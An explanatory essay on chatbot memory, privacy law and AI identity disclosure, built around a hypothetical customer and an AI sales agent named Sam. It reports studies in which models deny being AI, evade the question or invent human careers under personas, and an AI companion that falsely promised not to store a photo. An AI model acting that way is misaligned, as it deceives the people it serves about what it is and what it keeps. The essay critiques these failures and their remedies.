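When Maria wrote in month 3 that she had lost her job and lived alone, the firm's software turned both facts into notes that Sam can read months later. Whether or not the firm owes her loyalty in how it uses those notes, candour about them raises four questions:

- Does she know that the firm keeps a record of what she writes?
- Can she see it, correct it and have it deleted?
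- May Sam use what she confided to sell her something?
- May Sam write "I remember" when a model is reading notes, or when the firm has replaced the model that answered her in month 3?

Privacy law covers the first two in some detail and the third in vague terms. It hardly touches the fourth.

### What people tell a chatbot that remembers

Knowing about the record matters because it can change how freely people talk. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) had 127 Americans chat with a bot twice, about a day apart. For half of them, the bot called itself a friendly stranger and said it would not remember the conversation. For the others, it called itself a friendly companion, said it would remember, and showed the first chat above the second. One chat was about hobbies and the other about loneliness and lost relationships,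 in random order.

People who got the loneliness questions first were more comfortable with the stranger than with the companion (about 5.9 against 5.2 on a 7-point scale). For people who had talked about hobbies the day before, the difference in comfort was too small to distinguish from chance, and they enjoyed the loneliness conversation more with the companion (5.7 against 4.8).

A customer relationship usually follows the second order. Maria and Sam spent two months discussing set-up and batteries before she mentioned her job, so any wariness she might have felt about a bot with a memory had time to wear off. But the experiment can't isolate the effect of memory, because the two bots also differed in how friendly a relationship they offered. The chats typically lasted about three minutes, and the groups did not differ significantly in how honest they said they were or in how much they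 wrote.

The stranger's promise was also only partly true. Cox and colleagues logged every message from both groups for debugging and word counts, but did not read them. A firm could easily make the same kind of promise. If its software hid Maria's news from Sam but kept it in the customer database, "I won't remember this" would be true only of the model, though Maria would reasonably take it as a statement about the firm.

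Being remembered may also encourage people to say more. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026), 24 students held ten daily conversations of about five minutes with a voice agent that retrieved details from earlier sessions and opened each new one by referring to the last. The students gave ratings on five measures after every session, and only their comfort in talking about personal matters rose reliably, by about 0.08 points a session on a 7-point scale. When a student rated the agent's memory one point higher than usual, their comfort was about 0.17 points higher in the next session.

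This effect is small, and it may not come from memory alone. The memory rating averaged two questions, whether the agent remembered past conversations and whether it "understands me". Students also rated its memory higher after sessions they had enjoyed. The study had no comparison group whose agent forgot, so it can't show that a memory record causes people to confide. But one student's account suggests how much a lapse can matter. After the agent forgot her cat's name and repeated its questions, she began to treat it as speaking practice "rather than trying to build a relationship".

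The clearest accounts of people becoming less cautious as they come to trust a chatbot are from users much more attached to one than Maria is. For *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), Ma, He and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had had AI romantic partners. All described becoming more open as they grew closer, and 13 had disclosed personal details such as traumatic memories, medical conditions or their finances. One woman hesitated to send a photograph because she worried about privacy. Her AI partner replied, "You don't need to worry, I won't store it," and she sent it.

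A language model doesn't control what the company's servers keep, so it could not guarantee what it promised. The same is true of Sam. If Maria asks what the firm has stored, ordinary software should look up the record and its deletion date and put them in the reply, instead of letting the model write something reassuring.

### Seeing, correcting and erasing the record

Maria lives in California, where the California Consumer Privacy Act covers a firm of this size. The act is the state's nearest equivalent to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which would protect her if she lived in an EU city such as Dublin and the firm sold alarms there.

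| Maria's position | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | When it collects her data, the firm must state its purposes, who receives the data, and how long it keeps them | Much the same, at or before collection |
| Access | A copy of her data, normally within a month | A copy, normally within 45 days |
| Correction | The firm must correct errors without undue delay | The firm must make commercially reasonable efforts to correct them |
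| Erasure | On several grounds, including that the firm no longer needs the data | Data collected from her, with exceptions |
| A new purpose | Must be compatible with the original one, unless she consents or a law allows it | Must fit her reasonable expectations or the context, unless she consents |
| Marketing | She can make the firm stop using her data for it | She can stop the firm selling her data, but not using them to market its own products |

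Notice is the weakest of these protections in practice. A firm can usually give notice by linking to a privacy policy at sign-up, and by month 3 Maria has no reason to reread a policy about her alarm account. She needs the notice when she confides in Sam. Sam could reply, "I'm sorry to hear that. I can keep a note of it on your account or leave it out. Which would you prefer?" Customers might then confide less, which would suggest that they care whether the agent keeps a record.

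Maria's right of access covers opinions and inferences about her as well as her own words. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments on a candidate's paper are the candidate's personal data, so an opinion about someone can be personal data. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that the right to know extends to inferences a business draws about a consumer. If the firm's software has recorded that Maria "prefers low monthly payments", she should be able to see this under either EU or California law, even if she never said it.

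Erasing the note is harder in California, because the right to delete covers only information that the business collected from the consumer. Unless an exception applied, the firm would have to delete her text about losing her job, but it could argue that it may keep its own conclusion that she is short of money. One exception allows a business to keep what it needs to provide a service that the customer would reasonably anticipate within an ongoing relationship. Eight months of contact could therefore strengthen the firm's case for keeping the record.

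The firm also has to delete every copy. If it deletes only the entry in Maria's profile, the software could rebuild it from a summary of the conversation or from her original text. Ma and colleagues' participants had more basic problems. One could erase his chat history only by deleting the AI character. Another deleted her account and still received promotional texts.

Correction matters more as the months pass. Suppose Maria had written, "I'm on my own in the house until my sister moves in," and the software shortened it to "lives alone". By month 8 her sister has moved in and the note is wrong, but Maria can't correct it if she doesn't know it exists. The GDPR requires firms to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, but a firm rarely learns that an old note is wrong unless it shows the note to the customer.

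### May a confidence become sales material?

Under the GDPR, a firm must collect personal data for specified and explicit purposes and may not then use them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. To judge whether a new purpose is compatible, the firm has to consider its link to the old one, the context in which the data were collected, the firm's relationship with the person, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for her, and any safeguards. It must also tell her about the new purpose before using the data for it.

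The firm has a reasonable argument for using the note "lives alone", because it sells home security and someone who lives alone may want different equipment from a family of five. "Lost her job" is harder to defend. If the software uses that note to predict that she will take the lowest monthly price and overlook the exit fee, she could end up with a debt she can't pay. She would hardly have expected that use when she wrote to Sam. California's regulations also depend on what the consumer expects. One of their examples is a flashlight app, whose users would not expect it to collect their location.

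A firm could try to avoid the problem by listing marketing among its purposes from the start. But Europe's data protection authorities warned in a 2013 opinion that "marketing purposes", without more detail, is usually too vague. A notice would be specific enough to mean something to Maria if it said "We use what you tell our AI agent, including about your home and finances, to choose which offers to send you", though it might also make her hesitate.

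Neither law treats these two facts as especially sensitive. The GDPR's special categories include health, religion and sexual orientation, but not unemployment or living alone. California counts the contents of a person's text messages as sensitive unless the business is the intended recipient. Maria sent her texts to the firm, so the exception applies.

If the firm broke the rules, she could sue for compensation in the EU. In California she could only complain to the state's privacy agency or attorney general, because the Act allows private lawsuits only over certain data breaches.

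### New York's twelve-hour rule

New York has gone much further in a law meant for children. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that a chatbot may not have for minors. One is using information about the user's health or well-being, "or matters personal to the user", that the chatbot acquired from the user more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask for unlawfully obtained data, and any algorithm trained on them, to be destroyed.

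Brinsa (2026) points out in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that the rule limits the use of information but not its storage. He also relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot may be unable to use what she told it to warn her. The bill's wording supports this worry, since an allergy is plainly health information and the clause has no exception for safety.

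Accounts of the law differ on whether it affects adults. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) describes it as a ban that applies when a chatbot interacts with a child, while Brinsa writes that every user gets the child's version until proven an adult. The law's text is closer to Brinsa's reading. An operator may provide the listed features only if it does not actually know that the user is a minor and has used an approved method to determine that she isn't one. Under the bill's default rules, a user's own statement of her age is sufficient only if she says she is under 18.

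The law could therefore apply to Sam if Maria lived in New York. It covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language, even if it wasn't designed as a companion. It exempts customer service chatbots, but only if they are "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". Sam probably wouldn't meet that condition, because it responded to Maria's news about her job and asked how she was coping. New York's earlier companion law has no such condition.

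The firm would then have to check her age before Sam could use in month 8 what she had confided in month 3. It is unclear whether the checks it made when she signed her alarm contract would count. Once the firm had properly established that she was an adult, this law would not limit Sam's use of the notes. It also would not restrict facts the firm got from somebody else, because the clause covers only what the chatbot acquired from the user.

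The bill doesn't define a session, which could matter for a teenager who returns to a chat after an hour. But it doesn't matter for a five-month-old text in an unbroken thread, because the twelve-hour limit applies however a session is defined.

California took a different approach for children in SB 1119, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) lists as approved on 10 September 2026. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) described a version of the bill under which a companion chatbot would delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent consented to "persistent conversational memory". That version limited storage, so it would also have protected a child from leaks and from staff who read old chats. But it used the state's existing definition of a companion chatbot, which has an exception for business bots, so it would probably not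 have covered Sam even if Maria were 15.

### Silent use, open use and no use

No law specifies how Sam should handle an adult's confidence from one message to the next. The most detailed attempt at such rules comes from research on companion apps. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) reports interviews with 14 users of virtual characters and AI companions, eight of which were mainly about memory. Users often complained about memories that were accurate. One woman was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked if she was okay, because she had been low two days before. Another asked for an iced drink and got a reminder that she avoided cold ones. A third said "one week is enough" for remembering a passing mood, and wanted the companion to ask before using what it remembered.

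Guo and colleagues turned these accounts into instructions for a model. Before using a stored fact, the model should check whether the fact is still true, whether the person has permitted this use, whether the reply would be worse without it, whether there is a reason to use it now, and whether the fact supports the conclusion drawn from it. The model then ignores the fact, uses it without saying so, mentions it, or asks the person first.

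They tested the instructions on five models with 80 invented scenarios. Two other AI models compared the replies with those written under a short basic prompt, and preferred the new replies by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. In a follow-up with two of the five models, the comparison prompt kept the general advice on conversation and dropped only the rules about memory. The margins were then about 6 and 8 points, so much of the benefit may have come from the general advice. No human users judged the replies.

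The scheme is still a useful way to compare what Sam might do with the note that Maria lives alone. Suppose the three-year contract includes a panic button:

| Approach | Sam's text in month 8 | What Maria can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Silent use | "Our three-year plan comes with a panic button, so help is always one tap away." | That the firm is selling a panic button |
| Open use | "You told us in March that you live alone, so you may want the panic button in our three-year plan." | That the firm kept the fact, and why she got this offer |
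| Asking first | "May I use what you've told us about your household to suggest a plan?" | That the firm has kept something, and that she can refuse |
| No use | "Your contract ends next month. Here are all our plans and prices." | That she is getting a standard list |

Silent use is the worst of these in a sales message. Maria can't correct the note or object to its use, and she may think the message addresses her worries by coincidence. Guo and colleagues warn that "implicit use is still use", so a firm that had agreed not to mention her living alone could not honestly keep using that fact to choose her offers. In other messages, silence can be considerate. If Sam knows that she lives alone, it can leave out the usual line about asking someone else in the house to test the siren, and nobody would want the omission explained.

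When Sam openly uses what it remembers, Maria can correct it, for instance by replying that her sister has moved in. But open use can also be cruel. "You live alone, so who would hear you if someone broke in?" hides nothing about the record, but it plays on her fear. Open use can also be selective. If Sam mentions that she lives alone but not that she lost her job, it presents the offer as suited to her circumstances while omitting the one that counts against it, which is close to a half-truth. A firm that uses what she has confided to recommend a contract should also use what she has confided that weighs against it.

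Not using the note avoids all this, but Maria loses out if the panic button would suit her. Restraint can cause other problems too. In one of Guo and colleagues' scenarios, a user who was losing sleep over "that thing" had earlier described two worries, a delayed project and a lease. The model following the new instructions mentioned neither and asked the user to explain, which both judges rated as less helpful.

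It also takes more than an instruction to the model, because anything in its input can influence what it writes. The firm's software would have to remove the note first, both from Sam's input and from whatever system picks the offers.

Asking Maria first seems best. The question doesn't repeat what she confided, and she may not want to be reminded of it. Sam should ask before the firm's software chooses an offer, because after that her answer would make no difference. If she agrees, Sam can use both facts openly. If she refuses or doesn't reply, she should get the standard list with the exit fee included. Asking about every small preference would soon become tiresome, so the firm could ask only about personal matters that are relevant to a purchase.

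### "I remember" and the new model in month 5

In month 6, a model that the firm installed in month 5 might write to Maria, "I remember you telling me about your job." The firm could defend the sentence on the grounds that "Sam" is the name of the whole system, which received Maria's message and has kept its contents ever since. People also say "I remember" loosely, and a human account manager might say it after glancing at the file.

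But the account manager was there for the first conversation. If a new employee took over the account and claimed to remember that conversation, Maria would feel misled when she found out. One person Guo and colleagues interviewed said that when a character remembers something unprompted, "It feels like he is a real person." A firm should avoid giving that impression to someone who is about to sign a contract.

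The company loses very little by using the honest version. "You told us in March that you'd lost your job" is true whichever model or human employee writes it. Maria also learns from it that the company knows, not only Sam. Customers may prefer this wording. Another of Guo and colleagues' interviewees liked a companion that asked whether the jasmine she had made last time had dried yet, without announcing that it remembered.

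Whether the firm should have told Maria about the new model depends on how much such a change matters to people, and most documented cases involve AI companions. In February 2023, the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play from the app. Many users complained that their companions had become cold or turned into someone else, although the names and chat histories were the same. The company restored the feature for existing users the next month. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. So many people protested that it brought the older model back for paying subscribers within days.

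Ma and colleagues interviewed several people who had lost an AI partner because of a decision by a company or a creator. One lost hers to a model update, and another to new safety restrictions. A third wrote a farewell story "to give him a proper goodbye" after learning that the creator of her partner's character had sold it. But one man moved his AI partner to a different platform and regarded her as the same, though he kept the old chats because "that body is still part of her in a way." So people disagree about whether a companion survives a change of model, and a company can't settle the question for them by keeping the companion's name.

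Maria is not in love with Sam, and if the new model reminds her about the battery just as well, she has probably lost nothing she cares about. A notice for every change of model would also be noise. Still, this change might deserve a text for three reasons.

If Sam becomes noticeably warmer, blunter or better at selling after the firm replaces Sam's model, Maria may wonder whether she has done something to cause it, or whether a person has taken over. The firm can check for such differences before the switch by having both models answer the same old messages.

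The new model may come from another company, which would then receive her messages and notes. Under the GDPR, she can ask which companies receive her data, but the firm should tell her without being asked if the change surprises its own customers.

Suppose that in month 4 Maria wrote, "Please don't bring up my job again," and the old Sam agreed. If the software's summary left that out, the new model will have no record of the promise. The firm made that promise, so it has to store promises as carefully as it stores preferences, and check that they carry over to the new model.

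If any of these applied, a suitable text in month 5 would be: "We've changed the AI system that writes Sam's messages. It can read our notes from your earlier texts, including personal things you've told us. Reply NOTES to see, change or delete them." Maria would then learn about both the new model and the notes three months before the firm asks her to sign anything.

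## What do AI developers tell their models to say, and do the models do it?

The firm behind Sam probably doesn't own the model that writes Sam's texts. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent AI agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that almost all rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The model's developer therefore influences how Sam answers, because it trains the model and can set rules for it before the firm writes any instructions. In tests, though, many models denied being AI or dodged the question when given a human role, and one sentence of instruction was enough to stop even the most candid ones from disclosing it.

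### What OpenAI's rules leave to the firm

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Below them are OpenAI's system messages, then instructions from the developer (here, the business that builds on the model), then the user's, and finally guidelines, which context is enough to override. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later updates in December 2025 and August 2026, largely about teenagers, and neither summary mentions personas or confidential instructions.

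Under this ranking, Maria is normally the user, although she never chose the model. OpenAI's definition of a user includes someone who writes to an online shop's customer service chatbot. If she asks Sam not to mention her job, the model should comply unless the firm has instructed otherwise. But this depends on how the firm's software delivers her message, which she has no way of knowing. If the message reaches the model as a tool's output, as it might when an agent reads an inbox, any instructions in it have no authority by default.

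The firm can choose Sam's name, tone and job. OpenAI gives businesses "broad latitude" because it expects those that restrict their customers too much to be less competitive. That reasoning works for restrictions customers can see, such as a refusal to give refunds. But it works badly when the firm tells Sam to keep quiet about the renewal score, because Maria can't leave over something she doesn't know about.

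OpenAI tells its models to keep a business's instructions private by default, though they can usually share their own identity and capabilities. In one of its examples, a company called Acme tells its agent that it can't give refunds and that it should sound empathetic when it refuses them. Acme lets the agent share only the first instruction. A customer who asks for a refund is truthfully told that the agent can't give one, but doesn't learn that it was instructed to sound empathetic. In another example, a user asks whether the instructions contain a particular word. The model should decline to answer, and falsely saying "No" breaks the rules. OpenAI permits a lie only as a last resort, either to protect something explicitly marked confidential or when the user is clearly trying to trick the model into revealing its instructions.

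So if Maria asked whether the firm scores Sam on renewals, a model that followed these rules might refuse to answer, but it should almost never reply "No." She has less protection if she doesn't ask. The model must not quietly follow an instruction if doing so misleads the user, but OpenAI makes an exception for instructions marked confidential. The firm could therefore mark the renewal target confidential and have Sam pursue it without telling her. Like most of the statutes, these rules do more to make Sam open about being an AI than about what it is trying to get from her.

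The firm can't override the root rule on companionship, which forbids any relationship that undermines a person's capacity or desire for human ones. Sam could ask Maria how she is coping, but not suggest that she needs nobody else. Other commitments cover only OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises never to intentionally compromise a model's objectivity through system messages in these products, and to be transparent with their users about the important rules behind a model's behaviour. OpenAI encourages businesses that rent its models to offer the same transparency, but does not require it.

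OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, so what Sam would actually say is a matter for testing.

### What models say when someone asks

Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, put 20 versions of the question "Are you an AI?" to six text models. With the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", most models disclosed that they were AI nearly every time. When the instructions described a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most disclosed less than half the time. When the instructions also forbade Jane to say that she was AI, every model disclosed in under 1.5% of replies. When the researchers put "Always disclose you are AI when asked" in front of those instructions, disclosure still stayed below 25%.

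*RealityTest* (2026), a larger study from the UK AI Security Institute, used questions that people had written themselves. Its researchers described ambiguous conversations to 784 people in 49 countries and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were dealing with an AI. They put the direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models. Each model had a role, such as a bank's customer service representative, but no instructions about its identity. These are some of the results for text:

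| Model | Estimated rate of disclosure |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% |
| Grok 4 | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 13% |
| Mistral Large | 8% |

The settings ranged from scams to companionship. Models disclosed that they were AI in 35% to 40% of customer service cases and 22% to 29% of cold outreach cases. Sam's situation falls somewhere between the two, since Maria is a customer but Sam often writes first. About 35% of all graded replies lied by claiming to be human or denying being AI, and another 20% were evasive.

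The researchers also took the three most candid text models and the three most candid speech models and varied their instructions:

| Instructions to the model | Rate of disclosure across the six models |
|---|---|
| None | 75% to 91% |
| A role | 52% to 78% |
| A role and "Always stay in character." | Lower than with the role alone |
| A role and "Never say you are AI." | 3% to 27% |

Gausen and colleagues argue that disclosure should be part of the model's own behaviour, because a business can remove a label from a chat window but not what a model has learned. In the models tested so far, a five-word instruction is enough to stop disclosure, though the argument may hold for a model trained well enough. The researchers suggest training models to let businesses change their style and expertise but not turn off disclosure.

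The wording of the question affected disclosure more than the choice of model did. In text, wording accounted for 26% of the variation and the model for 18%. The least effective questions got an honest answer from Claude Haiku 4.5 only about 40% of the time. If Maria gets an evasive answer, she would do better to rephrase her question than to repeat it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked the same question five times in the same setting, it disclosed either every time or never in 82% of cases.

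Long conversations had no consistent effect on disclosure. After 20 messages, some models disclosed more in some settings and less in others. Those conversations were short compared with Maria's history with Sam, which will reach about 50 exchanges by month 6.

These results make the model swap in month 5 more important than it looked. If the firm moved Sam from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, the chance of an honest answer could rise from roughly 13% to 86%, and a move in the other direction could reverse that. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left it available to businesses at that time, so a company's agent could keep running on it. A newer model isn't always more candid, as Claude Opus 4.6 came out after Claude Haiku 4.5 and disclosed less. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and the rates for their successors may be quite different. When the firm compares the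 old and new models before a switch, it should therefore ask both a few hundred versions of this question under Sam's real instructions.

### When the question is indirect

Only 31% of the replies people wrote for *RealityTest* asked directly whether they were dealing with an AI. Others asked questions like "Are you married?" or "Can we video call?", and 37% did not test the other party's identity at all. Some of that 37% came from people who misunderstood the task, but other replies asked about the company or ended the conversation.

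An indirect question can lead a model to invent a human past. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, how they had acquired their knowledge. With no persona, they acknowledged being AI in 99.8% of replies. When given the role of a human professional, they did so in 36.2% on average, ranging from 60.1% for a financial adviser to 24.0% for a neurosurgeon. Some described medical school and surgical training that had never happened.

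Diep then tried changing the neurosurgeon's instructions. "Always prioritize honesty" raised disclosure only from 22.7% to 26.2%, while "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. Gausen and colleagues found that an instruction to disclose did little, but their models had also been told to conceal the truth, which Diep's had not. A specific instruction to be honest seems to work reasonably well as long as the firm doesn't contradict it elsewhere.

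The personas in Diep's study came with human careers, which gave the models a reason to invent career details. The firm could avoid that by telling the model, "You are Sam, the company's AI assistant." When Diep described models as AI assistants, they disclosed that they were AI in 99.9% of replies. The study didn't test an AI persona with a human first name, so the firm would still have to check that Sam discloses this too. If Maria asked how long Sam had worked there, Sam should answer that it is an AI and has no career to describe.

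### What the platforms document

Staufer and colleagues found no documented default of disclosing that the agent is an AI, either to users or to third parties, for 21 of the 30 agents in their index. The 13 business platforms in the index, which include Salesforce's and HubSpot's, generally leave it to the firm using the platform to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

Staufer and colleagues say that most agents do not disclose their AI nature by default. Their evidence supports a somewhat weaker claim, because they read public documents and wrote to the companies but did not test the agents. An agent whose documents don't mention disclosure might still disclose every time. Companies gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries.

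A business using HubSpot's Breeze fills in templates to create an agent, which can then respond to events without anyone approving each action. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and the business can't inspect how the underlying model behaves. If the agent told a customer it was human, each company could reasonably blame the part it didn't control. The business is better placed to prevent this, since it can test the finished agent before customers meet it.

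### Checking without the agent's word

Websites have a similar problem, because six of the agents in the index present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Staufer says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that website operators "can no longer distinguish" human visitors from legitimate agents or bots that copy content.

One remedy is a cryptographic signature, which at the end of 2025 only ChatGPT Agent used among the 30. It works like this:

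1. OpenAI creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other.
2. The agent's software uses the secret key to sign each request it sends to a website.
3. The website checks the signature against the published key. If somebody else sent the request, or altered a signed part of it on the way, the check fails.

This proves that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not who sent the agent or how much that person lets it spend. A fuller identifier would add the name of the person or company the agent acts for, what it may agree to, and when that authority expires. NIST, the US standards body, has been working on agent identity since February 2026.

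Such an identifier would be useful if Maria had her own agent, the sort that the AI AGENT Act would regulate. Before accepting a three-year contract at $40 a month, her agent could check that the alarm company had signed Sam's credential and that Sam had authority to make that offer. It could reject the offer if either check failed.

Maria's phone doesn't make this check. Even if it showed a tick beside Sam's name, the tick might prove only that the message came from the alarm company, which she already believes. To help her, the credential would have to indicate whether an AI or an employee wrote each text, and her phone would have to show that in plain words. She would then be trusting the firm for this information instead of the model. That is still an improvement, because ordinary software can record who wrote a message more reliably than a model can be trusted to disclose it.

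Watermarks, hidden patterns in AI-generated material, are also of little use here. They need a detector, and a two-line text has too few word choices to carry a reliable pattern. Gausen and colleagues consider a standard phrase, such as "AI alert", that would make any model disclose that it is an AI. They reject it because many people wouldn't know it, it would have to work in every language, and a fraudster would know which phrase to train the model to ignore.

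For now, the best way for Maria to check what Sam is would be to call the company on the number printed on a bill and ask a member of staff. Judging Sam by voice over the phone would be less reliable, since *RealityTest* cites a study in which listeners correctly identified AI-generated speech only about 60% of the time.

### Month 6: "Are you a real person?"

*RealityTest* counts Maria's question as direct, even though it doesn't mention AI. Gausen and colleagues would also require a clear answer. They distinguish what a system is from the role it plays, so Sam could truthfully say yes to "Are you the one who handles my account?" but not to "Are you human?" Maria never agreed to role-play, so Sam has no reason to stay in character.

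| Sam's reply | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "Yes, I'm Sam from the customer team." | It is a lie |
| "I'm Sam, and I'm here whenever you need me!" | It dodges the question, and she may take it as a yes |
| "I can't discuss that." | It is not a lie, but she still doesn't know |
| "No, I'm an AI system the company uses. Would you like to talk to a member of staff?" | Nothing |

If the firm has given Sam no instructions about identity, OpenAI's rules point to the last reply, since they usually allow a model to say what it is. If the firm has told Sam to keep its identity confidential, the confidentiality rules taken alone point to the third reply. That reply would break the law in Utah, where the firm must answer a clear request. The test results suggest that a model with such an instruction might well give the first or second reply.

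The firm shouldn't leave questions about identity to the model. Its software can look for them in each incoming text and send a fixed, accurate answer. Such a filter will miss some unusual wordings, so Sam's own instructions should require the same answer. *RealityTest* includes more than 500 direct questions in text form, which the firm can use to test both the filter and the instructions.

The software also needs to track who is writing. If an employee has taken over the thread when Maria asks, "Yes" is true but leaves her mistaken about who wrote to her for the previous six months. An honest answer would be, "Yes, I'm Dana, and I work here. Until today, our AI system wrote the messages from Sam."
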